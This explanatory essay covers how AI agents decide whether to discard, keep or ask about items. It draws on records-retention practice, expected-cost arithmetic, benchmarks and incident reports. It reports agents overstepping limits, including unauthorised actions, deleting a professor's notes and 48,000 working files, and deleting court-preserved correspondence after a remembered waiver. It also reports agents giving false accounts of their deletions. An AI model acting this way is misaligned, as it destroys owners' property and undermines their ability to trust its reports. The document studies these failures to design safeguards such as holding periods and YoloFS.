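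Two rules would be easy to add for voice recordings, but neither fits the class well. In the earlier invented example, the owners valued 60 of the 150 unopened recordings. "Keep all voice recordings" would protect a recording of a parent's voice, along with every recording that a phone made by accident in a pocket. "Delete voice recordings after ten years" would remove both.

Splitting the class helps. Suppose 80 of the 150 recordings are in a folder where an app saved them automatically, and the owners value 4 of those. The other 70 are in folders the owners made, and the owners value 56 of them. A rule that deletes only the first group removes 76 unwanted recordings and loses 4 valued ones. This rule is worthwhile only if losing a valued recording does less than 19 times as much harm as removing an unwanted one does good, which is very unlikely if the valued recording is of a parent's voice.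 The agent could go on splitting by length, date or the presence of speech, but eventually it would be examining each recording separately, which a schedule is meant to avoid.

The danger to the drawing is different. The owner might sensibly approve a rule that scrap paper goes in the recycling, and the agent might then classify the drawing as scrap. A rule protecting children's drawings would not help if the agent failed to recognise one. For both items, the safest part of the system is the federal default of keeping anything that no approved class clearly covers, though this would leave the spare room fuller than the owner hoped.

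The agent can draft the rules, but the owner should explicitly approve them. An owner who agrees to "delete old downloads" without seeing any is much like the archivists who relied on the FBI's descriptions. The agent could show the owner a dozen random files from the class, along with any that look unusual. If one is a scan of a birth certificate, the owner will probably want a narrower rule.

### What a schedule reveals about the owner's wishes

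A retention schedule records a judgement somebody has already made about a class of items, not an inference about any particular one. The judgement is still evidence of a preference. Somebody who approves deleting screenshots after a year has shown that they accept losing a few useful ones. But their approval doesn't show whether they want to keep the screenshot of their last conversation with a friend, which they may have forgotten about when they agreed to the rule.

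The main advantage of a retention schedule over an agent's own inference is that the owner can predict the result. Two agents that follow the same schedule and classify an item the same way will treat it alike, and the owner can find out what will happen to the screenshots before any are deleted. If a program instead scores each screenshot on dozens of signs, the owner may not know what to object to until something has been deleted.

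People can also challenge a written rule in advance. The National Archives' *Records Schedules; Availability and Request for Comments* (2026) invites the public to comment on agencies' proposals to destroy records. Those who still disagree can sue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. National Archives* describes a 2020 case in which the plaintiffs accused the archives of failing to assess the research value of records on matters including deaths, sexual assault and civil rights violations. Public rules make such objections possible, but the objections may come too late. The FBI had held its standing permission for 33 years when the Quakers and historians sued.

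The main weakness of retention schedules is that they miss exceptions. The federal system partly makes up for this by giving agencies more freedom to keep records than to destroy them. According to the National Archives, the periods in its newer general schedules are usually minimums, which agencies may extend for their own business needs without asking. An agent could have the same discretion. If it found funeral papers beside a sound file that a rule would delete, it would be allowed to keep the file and tell the owner why. It would not be allowed to delete something early because it inferred that the owner had lost interest. A wrong inference might then take up some storage space, but it would not cause a recording to be lost.

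AI tools could take over the tedious job of assigning records to classes, but agencies using them would have to follow the same law. William Fischer's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* confirmed that agencies may dispose of AI-related federal records only under an approved schedule. The guidance covers inputs, outputs and audit trails, so an agency that used AI to sort its files might have to keep the tool's log as well as the files.

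Anyone testing such a tool would need to measure separately how often it chooses the class an experienced records manager would choose and how often people regret what the schedule then destroys. A tool that assigned every closed field office file correctly under the FBI's 1946 schedule would have scored 100% on the first measure and still sent the surveillance logs to be destroyed.

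## When to act, when to ask and when to leave an item alone

Even a good retention schedule may not settle what to do with the recording and the drawing, so the agent has to choose whether to discard each one, leave it alone or ask the owner. That choice depends on how bad the loss would be, as well as how likely the owner is to value the item. A 5% chance that the owner values it is low enough to justify throwing out an old envelope, but much too high to justify discarding what may be the only recording of a parent's voice.

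### The expected cost of each choice

Let p be the probability that the owner values an item. Discarding it does harm only if the owner values it. Keeping it does harm only if the owner doesn't, because it then takes up space for nothing. Asking takes a little of the owner's time in either case. If the owner always answers correctly, the expected costs are:

- discard: p × the loss
- keep: (1 − p) × the cost of clutter
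- ask: the cost of a question

The agent should discard an item, keep it or ask about it, whichever has the lowest expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a valued item does 100 units of harm, storing an unwanted one does 2 and asking a question does 1. If p is the probability that the item is valued, the expected harm is 100p for discarding and 2(1 − p) for keeping. The agent should therefore discard the item when p is below 0.01, keep it when p is above 0.5 and ask when p is in between.

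| Chance that the owner values the item | Cost of discarding | Cost of keeping | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1 | Discard |
| 2% | 2 | 1.96 | 1 | Ask |
| 40% | 40 | 1.2 | 1 | Ask |
| 70% | 70 | 0.6 | 1 | Keep |

Questions are most useful when p is about 0.02, where each one saves nearly a whole unit. When p is 0.4, a question saves only 0.2 units, because an agent that couldn't ask would keep the item anyway, with little harm. An agent with time for only a few questions should therefore ask about items that are probably rubbish but would be terrible to lose. If it can't reach the owner, it should discard only items with p below about 0.02 and leave the rest alone.

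The agent can discard more freely if the owner can get a discarded item back. If a holding period cuts the loss from 100 to 5, the agent can discard anything with a p below 0.2, up from 0.01. It should still keep items above 0.5, because that threshold depends only on the losses from clutter and questions.

The penalties also differ from one item to another. A sound file takes up so little space that the penalty for storing it might be 0.1. If the penalty for asking is 1, the agent should leave the recording where it is. For a box of cables that fills half a cupboard, suppose the penalty is 10 for clutter and 30 for discarding something the person values. If the probability p that the person values the box is 0.1, the expected penalty is 3 for discarding it, 9 for keeping it and 1 for asking, so the agent should ask.

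When a loss is permanent, the agent needs very precise estimates to apply the rule, because it has to tell a probability of 0.5% from one of 2%. Owners wanted about one in seven of the files that Khan and colleagues' program, Aletheia, would have deleted. An agent using Aletheia should therefore ask about all the files it would delete if the loss is 100, but could discard them without asking if the loss is 5. The agent also has to guess the size of the loss, which may be harder to estimate than p for a keepsake.

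### Unreliable answers and too many questions

Owners sometimes give the wrong answer, perhaps because they have forgotten what is on a recording. If they are wrong 5% of the time and the agent does whatever they tell it, asking costs more:

1 + 0.05 × (100p + 2(1 − p))

Asking is now the best choice only when p is between about 0.012 and 0.13. Above that range, the agent does better to keep the item than to ask and risk the owner mistakenly saying "throw it out". The agent can make such mistakes less likely by playing the owner ten seconds of the recording before asking.

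An owner can also answer sincerely and later regret it. In Khan and colleagues' follow-up, people wanted to save about 14% of the files they had previously marked for deletion. If each regretted deletion counted as a loss of 100, the expected loss would be 14 for permanently deleting such a file and 1.72 for keeping it. If recovering the file were possible and counted as a loss of 5, the expected loss from deleting it would be only 0.7. A loss of 100 is too high for most of those files, but the comparison supports making deletions recoverable even after the owner has agreed to them.

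Repeated questions also become tiresome. Suppose each one costs 0.1 more than the last. With the original costs, an agent can always keep its expected cost per item to 1.96 or less without asking. The eleventh question costs 2, which is more than that, so the agent should stop after ten. It can cover more items with those ten by asking once about a whole box of cables, provided that the owner can see what is in the box. A tired owner may also start agreeing to everything, which would make the later answers less reliable.

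### Needing a fact and needing permission

An agent may need to ask because the decision belongs to somebody else, as well as to find something out. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that a flatmate doesn't want some old cables. The expected-cost rule favours discarding them, but the flatmate hasn't agreed to that, and the agent's confidence that they would agree doesn't give it permission.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of agents' action records for testing whether software can spot unsafe steps. It treats acting without the user's authorisation as a different failure from getting facts wrong or skipping a necessary check. In one example, a user asks an agent to compare hotels and the agent books one. Even if the user would have chosen the same hotel, they hadn't asked the agent to book it. In another, a user asks for a money transfer, which authorises the payment,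 but the agent should still confirm the account and the amount.

A request to clear out a laptop plainly authorises some deletions, such as emptying the cache, but it is much less clear that a request to clear a spare room covers the drawing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a principle from American agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf. An agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

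They turn this into a test for software. An agent may act if each assumption behind the action meets at least one of three conditions:

- What the agent has observed shows that the assumption is true.
- The agent has raised the doubt, and the user has settled it or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

The agent can't tell just by looking at the drawing that nobody wants it. It could ask, or it could put the drawing in a box and tell the owner. But telling the owner helps only if they have a real chance to object. If they're away for a month, a message on Monday doesn't give them that chance when the bin lorry comes on Tuesday.

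The agent should therefore check whether it has permission to discard an item before applying the expected-cost rule. Without permission, it can only ask or leave the item alone. With the original costs, it should then ask whenever p is below 0.5, even if p is only 0.001.

Some missing facts also have to come from the owner. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, distinguishes between details an agent can infer from a user's history and details only the user can supply, such as current circumstances. An owner's past purchases may show which devices the cables fit, but not that the owner promised the box to a friend yesterday.

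### Testing whether models ask at the right time

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well models make these choices. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally ran every scenario five times on each of ten models. These were GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI; Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic; Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash from Google; and Qwen 3.6 27B.

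The test includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios, each pair designed to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the downloads folder. The agent would move a thumbnail to the trash in one scenario, where the user could restore it for 30 days, and delete it permanently in the other. For each feature, the table shows the smallest and largest effects among the ten models.

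| What changed within the pair | Change in how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user had not requested the action | −78 to −100 |
| The action became irreversible | −17 to −63 |
| A mistake became more costly | 0 to −65 |
| Other people would see the result | +2 to −17 |

All ten models became more cautious when an action was irreversible, in line with the expected-cost rule, but some changed much less than others. The exact figures are unreliable because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also varied something else. When Pochampally used only the pairs without these extra differences, the effect of higher stakes fell from 42 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

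Models responded much more to what was at stake than to alarming words. One group of scenarios varied the file (a disposable cache file or somebody's thesis) separately from the wording ("permanently delete" or "remove"). On average, the more serious context made models 28 points less likely to act, while the wording changed the likelihood by only 2 points.

Pochampally also compared the models' choices with the majority view of three human annotators. Agreement ranged from 51% for GPT-OSS-20B to 73% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. To show how little such a score can mean, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule was to ask for information if the text contained certain phrases about missing facts, ask for permission if a risky word appeared outside the instruction, and otherwise act. It matched the annotators 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models.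 But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), whereas each model responded in the intended direction in 46 to 71% of them. Flash-Lite, which had the highest agreement, acted just as often when the stakes rose.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the scenarios where the annotators would have stopped, compared with 20% for Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite held back in 29% of the scenarios where the annotators would have acted, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For permanent deletions, Flash-Lite's mistakes are preferable because an unnecessary question does far less harm than a lost recording.

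Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, always including a way to ask the user a question. Every model asked for permission less often when carrying out these tasks than when judging a proposed action.

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
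| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The cause is uncertain because, in the tool version, the model had to work out the action for itself and reply in a different format, with no mention of permission. Changing only the format of the judging question, not its meaning, shifted how often one model acted by 52.5 points. Still, an owner shouldn't assume that an agent that answers carefully about deleting folders will check before deleting one.

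The wording of the agent's question also matters. When an agent asked only for permission and was told "Yes, go ahead with that action", it went ahead 97.5% of the time. When the same question also asked for a missing fact, it went ahead 75% of the time, because "yes" didn't supply the fact. An agent that wants to know who made the drawing and whether it may throw the drawing away should ask two questions.

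Clear rules removed most of the difficulty. When written policies settled each case, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. Their six mistakes were all unnecessary questions, prompted by details such as legal holds that the policy didn't require them to check. This supports agreeing on a retention schedule in advance, although no schedule will cover everything in the spare room.

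### When people disagree about the right answer

The three annotators, all computer science students, chose the same response in only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Two agreed on another 70, and all three differed on the remaining seven. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one annotator 53% of the time and with another 78%.

Pochampally also measured how often each student agreed with the other two on scenarios where those two gave the same answer. The rates were 74 to 80%, so Flash-Lite's 73% is close to what another person might score. Even a program that always matched the majority would ask too often for some owners and too rarely for others.

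The students were also more willing than the models to allow actions that nobody had requested. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to review a calendar for conflicts and describe what it finds, and the agent proposes moving a meeting. Most of the students would have let the agent move it, but the models would not. The students' view is reasonable here because the user can move the meeting back, but it would be a poor guide to unrequested deletions.

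How often someone wants an agent to ask is itself an implicit preference, and three students' preferences can't show what everyone wants. Until an agent knows its owner, it should ask more often than most people would like, even though a few of its questions will be annoying. The owner can then let it ask less often about particular kinds of item.

### Looking before asking

Agents could often avoid a question by looking around first. They had to do this in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test of unstated requirements because they could not ask the user anything. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the 56 scenarios about severe, irreversible mistakes, meeting every requirement in 50% of them.

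The researchers examined 156 attempts in which an agent met some requirements but missed others it could have discovered. One common fault was acting on what was visible at the start without looking further. Giving the models more time to reason hardly helped, adding about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for the others.

Newer models are much better at following up a visible warning. Zhao and colleagues gave agents requests such as deleting a folder that the user called empty, though its record showed one item. They tested 31 older models on this kind of task. The 27 that usually acted when the user was right still acted in 28% of runs when the user was wrong. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted when the user was wrong.

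In another set of tasks, the user described one record but two matched, such as two flight reservations under the same name. When the search listed both, 36 older models acted on one of them in 20% of runs. When it showed only one but gave a count of two, they did so in 54% of runs. The three newest models always opened the second record and never acted.

That caution depended on a sign that something was wrong. When the search returned the first reservation with no hint of another, the newest models acted in at least 93% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up distinguishes a case with one matching record from a case with two, any agent will act without asking first equally often in both. A better model can't overcome this limit, so either the search tool has to reveal the second record or the agent has to ask every time.

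For a clear-out, a tool that lists every copy of a photo is safer than one that returns the first copy it finds. A tool can also mislead an agent by leaving things out. If it doesn't list hidden files, the agent may conclude that a folder containing only hidden files is empty.

Agents that could undo an action weren't reliably more open about their doubts. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older models a restore tool, those that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. A restore tool reduces the loss from 100 to 5 only if the owner learns in time that something is gone.

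### Rules that nobody mentioned

An agent will usually notice if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish a job without noticing that it has broken a rule. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks after removing or blurring either the goal, the context needed to do the work, or the constraints, such as which private information the agent must not open. The study ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3), each with four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and context. The runs totaled 20,160, including repeats.

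With complete instructions, agents finished the task and kept to the constraints in 76.5% of runs. The results were very different when one kind of information was missing:

| Missing information | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

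When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents finished as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a constraint. They asked for clarification in about 5% of runs. When the instructions mentioned the constraints but left them unclear, agents asked slightly more often, in 5.8% of runs, and finished the task without breaking a constraint in 33.7%.

The zero is harsh, because it counts violations of rules the agents had not been given. In some tasks the tools gave little indication that the material was private, and an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect. Many exceptions in a home leave more evidence, such as a flatmate's name on a box. But an agent can empty the room without reading the name, so it has to look for such evidence deliberately.

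Most runs would still have failed even if someone had answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimated the success rate if every agent that asked had then performed as it did with full instructions. It would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because in most runs that broke a constraint the agent had never asked.

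The harness also affected how often agents asked. Across all the incomplete instructions, agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. Developers may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often without training a new model. An owner can also help, for example by mentioning before a clear-out that the top shelf belongs to the flatmate.

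### Permissions that spread

An owner who grows tired of questions may tell the agent to stop asking. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent remembers such a remark. First, an agent did a minor computer chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then wrote a note about the user for future sessions.

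In a new session, the same model received this note and a much more serious task, in which looking around would reveal a reason to check with the user. In some runs, the model received the full conversation about the chore instead of its note. The table shows how often five Claude models went ahead without asking in 100 everyday situations, such as cancelling a care visit.

| Model | No memory | Full conversation | Model's own note |
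|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 3% | 5% |

Part of the problem came from the models' notes. The user had waived confirmation for one small deletion, but the Claude models turned this into a standing rule in 69 to 94% of their notes, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 did so in only 15% of its notes, yet its unsafe actions also increased. The models also stopped making checks that would not have disturbed anyone.

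In one example, Opus 4.7 deleted a scheduled job and then wrote a note that it should not ask for confirmation of irreversible actions. Later, it had to apply retention rules for deleting old files from storage. An optional check would have shown that one storage area held eleven years of correspondence under a preservation order for a court case. The model deleted the correspondence in all ten simulated runs with the note and in none of the ten without it.

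Liang and colleagues designed these situations to expose the fault, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Real agents also have to choose among many memories, whereas these received the relevant note automatically. The low rate for Fable 5 suggests that stronger models may make this mistake less often, at least in this setting. But a busy owner might say "go ahead, no need to check" about a cache, and an agent that then deletes the drawing without asking has treated permission for one deletion as permission to delete in general.

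Recording the limits of each permission is a natural remedy, but it may not be enough. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that records where a preference applies and whether it still holds. If a user withdraws a preference, the system keeps the record and marks it as withdrawn, so that the agent can recognise the old preference when it comes up in different words. In Liang and colleagues' tests, however, even notes that judges rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest.

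It is safer for an agent to always ask before certain actions, whatever preferences it remembers. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, lets users turn off confirmation for routine commands, but its agents must still ask before submitting a job. They must also ask before changing files outside the user's working folders, because such changes could alter the agent's own permissions. Similarly, an owner could stop an agent from asking about screenshots but still require it to ask before deleting anything permanently.

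Actions approved separately can together produce a result the owner never wanted. Suppose an owner lets an agent delete the photos on a laptop because they are also on a phone. A month later, the owner lets it clear the phone, believing the photos are still on the laptop. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a record that combines earlier actions with the pending one and shows the user what they would do together. In tests, a monitor based on this record sharply reduced harmful outcomes. With such a record, the agent would ask the owner whether to delete the last copy of the photos, instead of whether to clear the phone.

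## Carrying out a discard so that it can be checked and undone

An agent can judge an item correctly, have permission to discard it and still delete something else. The owner then has to notice the loss and find a way to reverse it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, and found that many of the losses were permanent.

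Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. Actual harm or a demonstrated attack was described in 207 reports, and the other 83 described weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The table covers the 207, except those that didn't give the relevant detail.

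| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How did it react? | Carried on as if nothing was wrong 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with a lot of effort 29%, only partly or not at all 40% |

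These percentages are not failure rates, because coding agents have millions of users and nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a missing text file. The figure for users who noticed at once is probably the most misleading, because somebody who hasn't noticed a loss can't report it. Security researchers reported the cases in which the user never noticed, and these mostly involved stolen passwords and keys.

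In 130 of the 290 reports, the model did something other than what the user wanted. In 76 of these it pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. One agent, for example, deleted all of a project's code when it was supposed to delete only the files it had created. In 27 it used a tool incorrectly, as with the file named "~". Some reports fit more than one category, but none of the categories is specifically about misjudging which files the owner would miss.

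*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents break a rule that the user gave them earlier in a conversation. In its main example, a user tells an agent to get approval before deleting any email. Much later, after discussing other things, the user asks it to continue cleaning the inbox, and it starts deleting without asking. The researchers ran 103 scenarios five times on each model. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the latest request repeated the rule, and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only at the start of a long conversation.

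The scenarios were artificial and covered other actions as well as deletion, so an owner shouldn't expect exactly one lapse in eight. But the comparison suggests that repeating the rule with every new request is an easy precaution. Software that restored the forgotten rules and checked each action against them eliminated these lapses in the tests with GPT-5.5.

Even a small risk adds up over many deletions. If an agent has a probability of at least ε of breaking a rule each time it has the opportunity, then over n opportunities:

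P(at least one violation) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% risk of a violation at each opportunity, the probability of at least one violation in 100 opportunities is 63%. An owner who uses an agent regularly therefore needs a way to reverse its mistakes, however careful the agent is.

### Two incidents in autumn 2026

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of notes on constitutional law and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), on the Chinese news site Sina, adds that Claude told Baude what it had deleted before he noticed anything wrong, and asked whether he could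 restore the files from Dropbox. He recovered all of them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude had judged the notes worthless, and its task was to update them.

Two months earlier, a developer lost much more. Antipov (2026) relays the developer's account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a "mirror", a copy of a project for testing changes. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to other places on the disk. The script followed them and deleted the files there.

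The agent deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were the developer's working files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and the agent had finished ten earlier repair jobs without trouble.

The agent was right that the old mirror could be discarded but wrong about which files the script would delete. It could have checked this by listing the files, with their real locations, before deleting any. The list would have contained more than seven times as many files as the mirror itself.

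Both agents admitted what they had done, but only one of the users had a usable copy. Baude's copies survived on Dropbox. The developer used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a project, but the script damaged its store too. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had their contents. The developer had no other current copy.

A backup therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. It also helps if the agent promptly admits a mistaken deletion, because online services often keep deleted files for only a limited time.

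### Has an agent thrown away something it misjudged?

It is hard to find clear public cases of an agent examining a personal file and wrongly deciding that its owner wouldn't want it. Even when the user asked the agent to clear something out, reports tend to describe a different mistake. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports telling OpenAI's Codex to delete the unnecessary files in one project folder. Codex began deleting files across the whole drive, and the user lost about 700 GB. Codex may also have misjudged which files were unnecessary, but most of the lost files were outside that folder.

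Similarly, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Most people would agree that a temporary backup can be deleted once nobody needs it, but the agent had the wrong folder.

The shortage of such cases is only weak evidence that agents judge value well. A developer who loses 48,000 working files will find out quickly, because the software stops running, but an owner whose agent deletes the 2014 recording may never think of it again. The selection rule that Zhong and colleagues used could also have excluded some value errors, because someone who asks an agent to delete old photos and later wishes it had kept one did explicitly request the deletion.

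Zhong and colleagues did, however, observe something close to a value error while testing their own remedy.

### Holding changes back until the user approves

Their remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem, which is the part of a computer's software that stores files and keeps track of where they are. It lets an agent work freely but delays the permanent effects:

1. The agent works on what looks like the ordinary disk. When it edits a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. When it deletes a file, YoloFS hides the file from the agent but doesn't remove it from the disk.
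2. YoloFS writes each change in a journal, in order.
3. After each command, it takes a snapshot, a saved state that the agent can return to, and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If the agent sees a mistake, it goes back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes too, so the agent can return to them if going back was the mistake.
5. At the end, the user reviews the overall result and commits the changes, rejects them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

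Undoing a change doesn't help if an agent has already read a password, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens files in sensitive locations. The user can turn the answer into a standing rule for that location.

YoloFS runs only on Linux, and the developer with the mirror used Windows. A similar system for Windows could have shown the agent a list of 48,218 missing working files while the originals were still on the disk.

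The researchers first tested YoloFS on 11 small projects. In each, the agent had to run a command that looked routine but also did damage, such as a formatting program that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten projects and stopped to ask the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight projects. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them.

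In one of those three, the near value error, an installation script replaced the project's settings with standard ones. The agent read the new files and decided they looked "safe and expected for a dependency installation". It knew which files had changed but wrongly assumed the user wouldn't mind. An agent doing a clear-out could make the same mistake if it thought it was normal for an old recording to disappear.

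YoloFS still had the old settings, so the user could have rejected the change. But the test had no real users, so it doesn't show how often they would have spotted the problem. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each. An owner who has to approve a list of 800 deleted files may well click "yes" after reading the first twenty.

The second test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder. The researchers counted how often each program needed an answer from the user before it could continue.

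| Program | Success rate | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of permission requests Claude Code made during tasks, without making it less successful. That count leaves out the review at the end, which would have been short because each task involved a single operation. In a clear-out, the review could take longer than answering the requests would have.

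Delaying deletions also gives an owner with a full disk a reason to approve them quickly, because the files take up space until the owner commits the changes. Committing carries out the deletions, so the owner then needs some other way to recover the files after a change of mind.

### Destruction logs and second signatures

Records managers have long used slower versions of the same safeguards. ISO's records-management standard requires organisations to authorise destruction and document it. A destruction log typically lists the records destroyed, the rule that allowed their destruction, who approved it, and when and how staff carried it out.

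A log can save people from searching for something that no longer exists, although it can't bring anything back. It also helps a reviewer notice patterns, such as one clerk approving far more destruction than anyone else, but only if it records who approved each decision. Nobody could establish who had approved the decisions about the Infected Blood files.

An agent should be able to add to the log but not edit it. In 11% of the reports with a known reaction, the agent gave a false account of what had happened, so its own summary isn't enough. YoloFS meets this need by recording the changes itself.

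Many organisations also require a second person to sign before anything is discarded. How much this helps depends on what the second person looks at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each overlook 20% of mistaken discards. If they work independently, both will overlook only 4%. But if the second reviewer reads only the first one's description, "one sheet of scrap paper", they will probably approve discarding the drawing too.

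An owner who approves an agent's list is in the second reviewer's position and should see the drawing itself, or a good photograph of it, instead of the agent's label. A second AI agent could also help, but it may make the same mistake if it runs on the same model.

### Reappraising what an archive has kept

Archivists can also make the opposite mistake and keep records that aren't worth the space. Leonard Rapport, an archivist at the US National Archives, argued in *No Grandfather Clause* (1981) that accepting records once did not oblige an archive to keep them forever. He wanted archivists to reappraise their holdings from time to time and ask whether they would accept the same records if they were offered today. If not, he thought they needed a good reason to keep paying for storage.

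Karen Benedict replied in *Invitation to a Bonfire* (1984) that archives shouldn't routinely get rid of records to manage their collections. She accepted that a crisis might justify it, but she distrusted low use as a reason and doubted that present-day archivists would necessarily judge better than their predecessors.

One reason to share her caution is that mistaken discards accumulate, since no later review can bring back what an earlier one destroyed. If each review has a 5% chance of wrongly discarding any given valued item, about 40% of the valued items will be gone after ten reviews. An agent that clears out the same laptop every month would reach that point in less than a year.

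Rapport was still right that the case for keeping something can weaken, as it does for the cables once the camera they fit is gone. An agent can record why it kept each thing, for example "keep the cables until the camera goes", and reopen the decision only when that reason no longer applies. It would then not reassess the recording and the drawing every month on the same evidence. If the owner needs space urgently, the agent can reopen more decisions, starting with bulky things that are easy to replace.

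### A holding box for the spare room

For a spare room, the safeguards could work like this:

1. The agent photographs each thing it proposes to discard before moving it, so that the picture also shows where it was. For the drawing, that means a photograph of it between the pages of the book.
2. It adds each photograph to a list, with the date and its reason for discarding the thing.
3. It puts the things in a box marked with the date and keeps the box well away from the bins.
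4. The owner goes through the box, or at least the photographs, and takes back whatever they want.
5. Only after that review does anything go out for collection, and the agent records what went and when.

The holding period has to be long enough for the owner to discover that they need something. Suppose they use a cable once a year and the agent boxes it on a random day. A 30-day holding period has only an 8% chance of including the day they look for it, while a full year is certain to include it. A year is easy to allow for files, which take up little room. For a large box in a small flat, the owner may prefer a few weeks and accept the greater risk.

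Waiting does little to protect things the owner has forgotten, so the review matters more than the date on the box. An owner who never opens the box hasn't agreed to lose what is in it, so if the period ends without a review, the agent should remind the owner and leave the box where it is. Boxes may then pile up, but the owner can agree in advance that some things, such as empty bottles, can be discarded without waiting.

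On the laptop, a dated folder can serve as the box. It gives the owner time to change their mind and recover a file, which makes discarding it less harmful, so the owner can tolerate more mistakes from the agent. But a script that deletes the wrong things may also delete a folder on the same disk, so the owner also needs a separate backup that the agent has no permission to change.

Some things shouldn't go in the box. If the owner has asked the agent to destroy old diaries so that nobody can read them, leaving them in a box for a year defeats the purpose, and a list with photographs of the pages would be even worse. The agent should confirm which diaries the owner means, destroy them and record only that it did so.

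### Counting the losses that nobody reports

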